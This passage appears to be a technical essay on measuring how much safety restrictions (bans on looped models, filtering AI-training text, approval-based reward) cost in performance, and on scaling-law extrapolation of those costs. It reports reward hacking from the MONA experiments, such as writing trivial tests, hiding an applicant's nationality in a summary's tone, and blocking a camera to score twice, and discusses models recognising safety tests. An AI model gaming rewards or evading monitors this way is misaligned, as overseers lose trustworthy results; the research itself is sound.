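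*Truncate or Not?* (2026) probably has the fairest comparison of losses. It compares a looped model with an ordinary one at each of three compute budgets, using the best size and number of tokens for each model and three seeds per model. The looped models' losses were within 0.008 of the ordinary models', with 27–32% fewer parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary). The difference in loss shrank as the budget grew, and at the largest budget, 2.1·10^19 FLOPs, it was smaller than its standard error. With 8% more compute, the looped model had the lower loss.

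A ban on loops therefore does not make models worse at this scale if loss is the only measure, but the result is different on reasoning tests. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* reports that in earlier comparisons at equal compute, looped models had a higher loss and recalled fewer facts than ordinary models, but did about as well or better on reasoning tests.

The benefit of looping may also grow with compute. *Parcae* (2026) trained models with 140 and 370 million parameters and found that the best average number of loops rose roughly as compute to the power 0.40, so a hundredfold increase in compute raises it about sixfold. This holds for a fixed number of parameters, but a developer can also use the extra compute to add layers. Astral Codex Ten argues that a new layer is worth more than a repeated one because it gives the model more room for knowledge.

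The largest model that may use loops is OpenAI's Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts a report in *The Information*, based on one anonymous source, that Astra uses recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it, but said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* says the change seems to make OpenAI's models more capable. If so, forbidding loops would make frontier models less capable, but measuring the loss would require comparing Astra with a similar model trained without loops.

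The performance lost to a ban on continuous thoughts is even harder to estimate, because methods for reasoning with them are immature. When a model reasons in text, a developer can sample several solutions and use a second model to pick the best. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) tried this with COCONUT. The samples often included a correct solution, but training a second model with the usual methods to identify it brought only marginal gains. A comparison made now sets a well-developed method against a new one, so it would probably understate the ban's later effect on performance.

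Astral Codex Ten adds that nobody can yet train a model to reason internally for an arbitrarily long time, partly because models learn how to reason from human-written text. Until someone can build such a model, nobody can measure what developers would lose by forbidding it, at any model size.

### Withholding text about AI training and evaluation

A filter that removes text about how developers train and test AI systems is meant to leave a model less able to tell when it is being watched. It could also make the model worse at legitimate work on AI, such as designing experiments or building tests for other models.

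*Alignment Pretraining* compares models with 6.9 billion parameters trained with and without text about AI. Its filter removes general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines and other non-human minds, but keeps basic knowledge about AI. This is broader than a filter aimed only at text about training and testing AI. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating other text. They also trained models on unfiltered text with added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, either throughout training or only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

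The table shows scores in percent after all the models had the same further training as assistants. IFEval tests instruction following, PopQA tests factual recall, and CUTE tests understanding of spelling.

| Training text | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 62 | 11 | 33 | 49 |
| Filtered | 53 | 83 | 35 | 65 | 61 | 10 | 28 | 48 |
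| Good examples added throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 62 | 10 | 31 | 45 |
| Good examples added at the end | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 61 | 10 | 32 | 47 |

The filter lowered the average by about a point, and half of that came from the spelling test, which has no obvious connection to AI. With only one run per recipe, the difference may be noise.

None of the seven tests measures work on AI, so the result is weak evidence about the ability that the filter is most likely to damage. Adding a test of that work wouldn't have solved the problem with models this small, because both would probably have failed it. *Alignment Pretraining* states that its models lack long-context reasoning, tool use and the ability to act as agents, all of which a model needs to carry out an AI experiment.

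Measurements of the filter's benefit also have a floor effect. The researchers couldn't test whether filtering prevents scheming because their models weren't capable of scheming, so they asked the models to choose between two actions in short written scenarios. Before assistant training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, and the model given good examples throughout training 9%. On questions from sources that the synthetic documents did not cover, the rates were 40%, 22% and 6%.

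Adding text about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices more than filtering did, but lowered the average test score by 2 to 4 points. It can't fully replace a filter because, according to the paper, discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when someone is reading that reasoning, and good examples don't remove that knowledge.

### Rewarding approved steps

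Rewarding a model for each step its overseer approves, instead of for the long-run outcome, makes it less able to discover effective strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. *MONA* gives the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer who approved only moves that looked good would have discouraged it.

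*MONA* compares ordinary reinforcement learning with approval-based training in three small environments. Both methods received the same step-by-step feedback. Two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small commercial language model from Google, on tasks with two steps:

- In the programming task, the model wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its reward was high but its code did badly on a thorough set of hidden tests. The approval-trained model earned less reward and wrote better code.
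- In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. The approval-trained model did about as well as anyone could without using nationality.

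Approval-based training lowered reward in both tasks. But it improved the score on the hidden programming tests, and in the loan task the extra reward earned without it came from the misconduct that the restriction was meant to prevent.

The comparison doesn't rule out that the restriction reduces performance. Neither task offered a strategy that was both good and hard to understand, like Move 37, so the unrestricted model couldn't benefit from its freedom to look for one. This floor effect came from the tasks, so a larger model would not have changed it. The researchers expect that approval-based training may reduce performance, and they don't recommend it for current systems.

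Outcome rewards may help most on long tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) examines agents that act over many turns. The original model assigned the trained model's individual actions about the same probability as its own. But over a whole successful run, small differences added up to a log-probability gap of about 228, compared with 26 for the original model's own successes. If these are natural logarithms, the original model would produce one of those exact runs about 10^99 times less often than the trained model. This exaggerates the difference, because many wordings can carry out the same plan, but it fits the paper's finding that trained agents complete tasks the original model fails even after repeated attempts.

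A two-step test could miss most of a restriction's effect on long tasks. Suppose an unrestricted model gets each step right 98% of the time and a restricted one 97%. If every step has to be right, their success rates are 96% and 94% on a two-step task, but 36% and 22% on a 50-step task.

The quality of the overseer also matters. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reused the third environment, a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original results, agents cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and did the intended task 99.9% of the time under perfect approval. When Heath trained a model to supply the approval, the best agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

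The 88-point drop is very weak evidence about how much imperfect approval reduces performance. Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents, and Heath attributes the failure to too little training.

Basing an overseer's approval on real outcomes may improve its judgment and reduce the performance lost to the restriction, but it brings back the incentive that the restriction was meant to remove. *MONA* tested approval based on what happened when a frozen copy of a model finished the task, and the agent again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality.

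### A substitute that small models can learn

A developer can measure how much a similar restriction weakens an ability that small models can learn, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. For a filter on text about AI, the substitute could be another technical field. For approval-based reward, the substitute could be chess with a weak chess program as the overseer, because a small model trained on the results of games might learn to play better than the program that judges its moves. For readable reasoning, the substitute could be puzzles in which the developer sets the number of steps.

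The estimate depends on whether the substitute behaves like what it replaces. A subject that makes up 1% of the training text is a poor substitute for one that makes up 9%. Likewise, a subject explained in passing in texts from many other fields is a poor substitute for one found only in specialist papers. König and colleagues warn that researchers who use a substitute may measure a different effect from the one they want to know about.

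Trying several substitutes gives some idea of how much the answer can vary. Suppose filters on three subjects lower scores in neighboring fields by 1, 3 and 8 points, an average of 4. If the effect of filtering a fourth subject came from the same bell-shaped distribution, a 95% range for it would run from about a 14-point gain to a 22-point drop. Three substitutes can show that a drop of several points is plausible, but they can't rule out a much larger one.

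### Applying the restriction late

Another option is to copy a model that already has the ability and restrict the copy from that point on. This avoids the floor effect and takes a small fraction of the compute of a full training run, but the copy keeps what it learned before the restriction began.

When small models lack the ability that a data filter is meant to restrict, estimates based on them usually understate the filter's cost. Methods for removing knowledge from a finished model don't solve this. Rathi and Radford cite several studies in which a little finetuning brought the knowledge back, and if the knowledge is still there, the model's other abilities can still draw on it.

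Even when a developer adds text instead of removing it, timing can change the estimate. *Alignment Pretraining* compared a model given good examples throughout training with one given them only at the end. After assistant training, the two made misaligned choices at similar rates, 13.2% and 15.2%, but their average test scores were 4 and 2 points below the unfiltered model's. A developer who had tried only the late version would have measured half the drop in scores, although the difference could be chance because each version was trained only once.

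The error can also go the other way. König and colleagues describe privacy research that uses finetuning on private data as a substitute for pretraining on it. Finetuning repeats each example many times, while pretraining usually includes it once and the model often forgets it, so the experiments overestimate how much private data a pretrained model leaks. A developer who relied on them might give up performance for unnecessary privacy protection.

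For restrictions on architecture, the model needs time to adapt. Suppose a looped model scores 60% on a reasoning test. Removing its loops lowers the score to 35%, and further training without them raises it to 52%. A model trained without loops from the start, with the same total compute, would have scored 55%. The true cost is 5 points, but the late estimates are 25 points without the extra training and 8 points with it. (These numbers are invented.)

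Restrictions on reinforcement learning are the best suited to being applied late, because this training starts from an existing model anyway. The copy of the model should come from before any training on outcomes, or it may keep the strategies that the restriction is supposed to prevent. *MONA* had a related problem, because Gemini 1.5 Flash was already well trained for programming. *MONA* therefore told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn, and suggests that this affected its learning in subtle ways.

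### The whole value of the ability as an upper bound

A restriction can't take away more of an ability than the unrestricted model has. If a developer can list every kind of task that depends on the ability, the average cost is at most

Σ w · (S − S₀)

- w is the share of all tasks that are of this kind.
- S is the unrestricted model's score on them at the target scale.
- S₀ is the score of a model without the ability, such as 25% on a four-option test.

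Suppose 5% of the tasks people bring to a model need detailed knowledge of AI training, and the unrestricted model would complete 60% of those tasks. Withholding that knowledge would lower the average completion rate by at most 3 percentage points, which is the loss if the restricted model completes none of them. A developer willing to accept that loss can adopt the filter without further measurement.

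The weights should reflect how much the tasks matter as well as how common they are. A company that wants its model to help with its own AI research may care more about that 5% than about the rest combined. The bound also assumes that the list of tasks is complete. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the filtered model's largest drop was on spelling, which few people would expect to depend on reading about AI. A restricted model can also score below S₀ if it becomes confidently wrong instead of guessing.

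The bound is too loose to be useful for readable reasoning, because nearly every hard task involves reasoning. A developer can get a tighter bound by using a model that already reasons in text as the baseline. If the best such model would complete 70% of the tasks at the target scale, internal reasoning can add at most 30 percentage points, whatever form it takes.

A similar bound applies to approval-based reward. If training on outcomes would raise a model's score from 40% to 70%, a developer who trains on approval instead loses at most 30 points, because they can always go back to the model from before the training. Calculating this bound requires a good estimate of what outcome training would achieve, and for long tasks that no current model can complete, the developer may have to assume a score of 100%.

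### When larger models infer what was withheld

A large model may work out withheld facts from the text that remains, which would make a filter less effective but also less harmful to the model's useful abilities. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that contained occasional French phrases. They also warn, citing Treutlein and colleagues (2024) among others, that a model may form useful representations of passages it reads even if it is never trained to predict them. A filter that leaves basic knowledge about AI in the training data gives a model much more to reason from than GPT-2 had in those French phrases.

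A filter's cost and its effect can shrink at different rates as a model recovers the withheld facts. Suppose a filter withholds many facts that are useful for legitimate work on AI, five of which could also help a model recognize a safety test, and the model recovers each fact independently with the same probability. The table shows the remaining cost, measured as the share of useful facts still missing, and the remaining effect, measured as the chance that the model can't recognize the test.

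| Chance of recovering each fact | Cost remaining | Effect remaining, if any one of the five is enough | Effect remaining, if the model needs all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 59% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 20% | less than 0.1% | 67% |

If a large model needs only one fact to get around the filter, it could do so while still being worse at a fifth of the legitimate work. If it needs all five, the filter's trade-off improves with scale, because the harm to legitimate work shrinks much faster than the filter's protective effect.

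Some evidence suggests that models can't yet infer the facts that filtering removes. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filters on medical text became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters. But models of that size are poor at drawing conclusions from scattered evidence, so the trend may not continue. A developer could check by asking filtered and unfiltered models of several sizes about the withheld facts and comparing their loss on the correct answers. If the gap starts to close as the models grow, estimates from small models are probably too high for both the cost and the effect of filtering.

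Something similar may happen with readable reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with a lower pretraining loss reason better without writing anything down, as do models with certain architectural changes. Under a rule against loops and continuous thoughts, a large model could therefore solve more problems in its ordinary layers than a small model could. It would lose less from the rule, but a monitor would also learn less from its written reasoning.

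## Testing the estimate with a larger run, and reporting it

Only a larger experiment can show that the result of a small comparison holds at the target scale, however careful the comparison. The developer can forecast the effect of the safety restrictions at a model size left out of the fit, train both models at that size, and compare the result with the forecast. In the plan below, this check takes about four fifths of the experiment's compute, and the whole experiment takes about 9% as much compute as a single run at the target scale.

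### What small runs cannot show

König and colleagues separate four questions about any experiment of this kind:

- Statistical validity: is the estimate more than noise?
- Internal validity: did the change in the recipe cause the difference?
- Construct validity: did the researchers use the real change and the real outcome, or substitutes for them?
- External validity: does the effect carry over to the recipe that matters?

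A well-run small comparison can settle everything on this list except external validity. Enough seeds deal with the noise. If the runs differ only in the restriction, then the restriction caused the difference, and the developer can apply the actual restriction and the actual test. For external validity, König and colleagues write the necessary assumption as

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

- τ is the effect of a change a (here the restriction) on an outcome y (such as a test score).
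- ψ is the recipe at the target scale and ψ′ its scaled-down version.

Small runs measure only the right-hand side. Even a thousand of them, which would measure it very precisely, would give no direct evidence about the left-hand side. If the effect changes with scale, as the gap in loss does when a restriction acts as a compute multiplier, the developer needs a rule for how it changes, and small runs can't confirm that the rule holds at larger sizes. König and colleagues point out that researchers who say there is a scaling law are usually claiming external validity across scale.

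Small runs have often predicted the pretraining loss of much larger ones correctly, as with a 67-billion-parameter model whose loss was predicted from runs with a thousandth of its compute. Predictions are especially likely to fail when the training recipe changes, such as when developers use a new data mix or learning rate, and forecasts of benchmark scores have had mixed results. Forecasts have therefore been most reliable for the loss of one fixed recipe at different sizes. Estimating the cost of a safety restriction requires forecasts for two recipes, and developers usually know one of them much less well.

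Besides a larger run, König and colleagues mention two other sources of evidence, theory and a field's experience of which results tend to transfer. A developer who had seen ten architectural rules keep the same compute penalty from small models to large ones could reasonably expect the same of an eleventh, but nobody has a record like that for safety restrictions yet.

### Forecasts made before the large run finished

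OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a highly accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law plus an irreducible loss term to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without looking at partial results.

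The other forecast concerned the programming problems in HumanEval. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted the law

−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where C is compute, α and k are positive constants, and the average runs over a group of problems. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI kept only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training ended. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for four of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

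The forecast therefore covered abilities that small models already had to some degree. The 15 excluded problems test the abilities most like those that a safety restriction might damage without any sign in small models. OpenAI also didn't publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation or try a different curve.

Developers still choose recipes this way. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) lists a scaling-focused framework for pretraining decisions as part of the company's process. The closest published equivalent to the GPT-4 forecasts comes from Marin, a project that publishes its training recipes. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a series of models trained in 2026 with 3·10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. The team registered a forecast of the loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, using 300 times less compute than its training run. The final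 loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. Marin has released the models, the recipe and the data behind its graphs, so anyone can refit the scaling law.

Marin also forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Accuracy on these tests stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs (a floor effect), and a three-hundredth of 10^23 is only about 3·10^20. The team therefore first predicted a smooth score, such as the probability of the correct option, and then converted it to accuracy with a curve fitted to other developers' models. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also predicts task performance in two steps, because ordinary power laws for loss don't model it accurately. In a safety comparison, the curve would be fitted to models trained without the restriction, and it might not hold for the restricted model.

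Before training, Marin then publicly predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for any one token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the finished model reached a lower loss than predicted. If a developer's unrestricted recipe beats its forecast in this way and the restricted one does not, the developer has underestimated the cost of the restriction.

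None of these forecasts was about the difference between two recipes, which is harder to predict. On a loss of 2.25, an error of 0.2% is 0.0045. If the forecasts for a restricted and an unrestricted model are both off by that much in opposite directions, the predicted gap is off by 0.009, almost half of a true gap of 0.02. Errors in the same direction would mostly cancel, and they may well be common when the recipes are similar, but the developer has to train both models to find out whether they occurred.

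Larger runs can also fail in ways that smaller runs don't. When Marin scaled its recipe from 8 to 32 billion parameters, most of it transferred, but the loss became unstable after around 70,000 to 80,000 steps and the team had to change the recipe. A restriction might make that kind of failure more or less likely, and comparing models too small to have the problem would not show this effect.

### Why errors at some sizes matter more

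When a developer extends a fitted line far beyond the data, the forecast depends mostly on the smallest and largest models in the fit. An error in the result for either one tilts the line, and the tilt changes the forecast more the further the line extends. An error for a model in the middle of the range only shifts the whole line slightly up or down.

Lourie and colleagues give the exact formula for a straight line through the logarithm of the loss plotted against the logarithm of size:

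h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / Σ(u_k − ū)²

- K is the number of sizes in the fit.
- u_j is the logarithm of size j, ū is the average of these logarithms, and u* is the logarithm of the size in the forecast.
- h_j is the leverage of size j, the amount by which the forecast moves when the measurement at that size moves by one unit.

With four equally spaced sizes and a forecast one step beyond them, the leverages from smallest to largest are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so an error at the second-smallest size doesn't affect the forecast. The formula is exact only if the developer knows the irreducible loss and subtracts it, though Lourie and colleagues expect ordinary fits to behave quite similarly. The formula also applies to the gap in loss between two recipes if that gap shrinks as a power of compute.

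Suppose a developer wants to estimate the performance gap a restriction would cause at 34 billion parameters. The developer plans to fit a line to the gap at 34, 134 and 537 million parameters, and to hold out the result at 2.1 billion to check the line. Each size is four times the one before. If training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a run at one billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 1,024 at 34 million.

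| Size | Compute per run, in billion-parameter runs | Leverage on the forecast at 2.1 billion | Leverage on the forecast at 34 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 1/1,024 | −0.67 | −1.67 |
| 134 million | 1/64 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 537 million | 1/4 | 1.33 | 2.33 |

If the measured gap is 10% too large at 537 million parameters, the forecast for 34 billion is about 25% too large. The same error at 134 million makes the forecast only 3% too large, while at 34 million it makes the forecast about 15% too small.

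### Dividing the compute

Most of the tuning runs should go to the smallest models and most of the compute to the largest ones in the fit. Lourie and colleagues derive the best division from the leverages, the compute per run, and the rate at which more tuning runs bring a model closer to its best loss. If tuning is equally hard at every size, with two effective hyperparameters, the number of runs at each size should be proportional to

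√(|h_j| / c_j)

where c_j is the compute for one run. For a tuning budget of eight billion-parameter runs per recipe, this gives:

| Size | Tuning runs per recipe | Compute, in billion-parameter runs |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 377 | 0.4 |
| 134 million | 42 | 0.7 |
| 537 million | 28 | 7.0 |

The middle size gets fewer runs than its compute use alone would suggest because it has so little leverage. I would treat these numbers as a starting point, since Lourie and colleagues have not yet tried the method in practice. The method also minimizes only the error from incomplete tuning, so it doesn't protect against seed noise or a badly chosen curve. A developer who dropped the middle size altogether would have only two points and could not detect a departure from a straight line.

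After tuning, the developer uses the best settings to train six new seeds of each recipe at each size. The winning runs from the search shouldn't count, because the best of several hundred runs was probably lucky as well as tuned well. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.005 across seeds, six seeds per recipe give a standard error of about 0.003 for the gap between the recipes. Together, the new runs for both recipes take about as much compute as training a billion-parameter model three times.

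The developer now writes down a forecast for 2.1 billion parameters before training the models. Larger models are less sensitive to their settings, so trying three learning rates per recipe may be enough before running the six seeds. That makes 18 runs, each with four times the compute of a run at one billion parameters, so together they use as much compute as 72 of those smaller runs. The whole experiment uses as much as about 91 of them, while a single run at 34 billion parameters would use as much as 1,024.

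If the forecast fails, the developer can refit the curve to all four sizes, but the new curve will need a new check, because results from the 2.1-billion-parameter models can't test a curve that was fitted to them.

### What to report

A single number with an error margin can mislead, because the margin usually assumes that the developer fitted the right type of curve. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) reports a simulation in which standard confidence intervals were too narrow beyond the fitted range of compute. Readers can judge the estimate better if the developer also reports the result from another type of curve that fits the small runs about as well. For scores on a single task, there may be no obvious type of curve to start with. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no simple type covers all the ways such scores change with scale.

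Suppose a rule halves the number of layers in a model and widens each layer to keep the number of parameters the same. The rule is meant to limit how much a model can work out before it writes the next word, so that long reasoning has to appear in text. In this example, the unrestricted model's reducible loss is 2.1 at 34 million parameters and falls with a compute exponent of 0.15. The table shows four invented measurements of the gap in loss, and two curves fitted to all four after the check.

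| Size | Measured gap | Compute multiplier only | Compute multiplier and constant offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| 134 million | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 537 million | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 2.1 billion | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| 8.6 billion | – | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| 34 billion | – | 0.008 | 0.012 |

A constant offset alone is out of the question, because the gap fell by two thirds. Both of the other curves fit within the noise. The developer's report could then look like this:

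| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Half the layers, each wider, with the same number of parameters |
| Baseline | The best unrestricted recipe found with the same number of tuning runs |
| Range of sizes | 34 million to 2.1 billion parameters, six seeds per recipe at each size |
| Distance extrapolated | From 2.1 to 34 billion parameters, or 256 times the compute |
| Assumed form of the penalty | A compute multiplier: the restricted model needs 22% more compute to match the unrestricted one |
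| Result under the rival form | With a constant offset of 0.005 as well, 37% more compute at 34 billion; with the offset two standard errors higher, 60% |
| Held-out check | Forecast from the three smaller sizes: 0.018 at 2.1 billion. Measured: 0.019, with a standard error of 0.003. The rival form's forecast was 0.025, which the result doesn't rule out |
| Abilities at chance in both models | MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. No estimate of the points lost |
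| What would overturn the estimate | A gap above 0.018 or below 0.006 at 8.6 billion parameters, with six seeds per recipe |

Extrapolating to 256 times the fitted compute is close to the 300 times that Marin covered successfully for a single recipe. The same extrapolation is much more worrying for a restriction on reinforcement learning, because published tests of reinforcement learning scaling curves reach only two to three times the fitted compute.

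The row on abilities at chance matters most for this rule. Solving a problem without writing down the steps is the ability that fewer layers are most likely to weaken, and models with 2.1 billion parameters have very little of it. The 22% estimate is based only on pretraining loss, so the developer should say next to the number that it may be too low for hard problems.

In the last row, the developer commits to a result that would count against the estimate, but testing the estimate this way would take a lot of compute. Training six seeds of each recipe at 8.6 billion parameters would take three quarters of the compute of the 34-billion-parameter run. Two seeds per recipe would take a quarter, but would widen the range of gaps compatible with the estimate to between 0.002 and 0.022. Even six seeds might not show which of the two forms is right, because the forms' forecasts at that size differ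 by only 0.004.

If the developer adopts the rule anyway, the developer can compare the restricted model's final loss in the large run with the predicted value. Testing the prediction for the unrestricted model would require training that model too.
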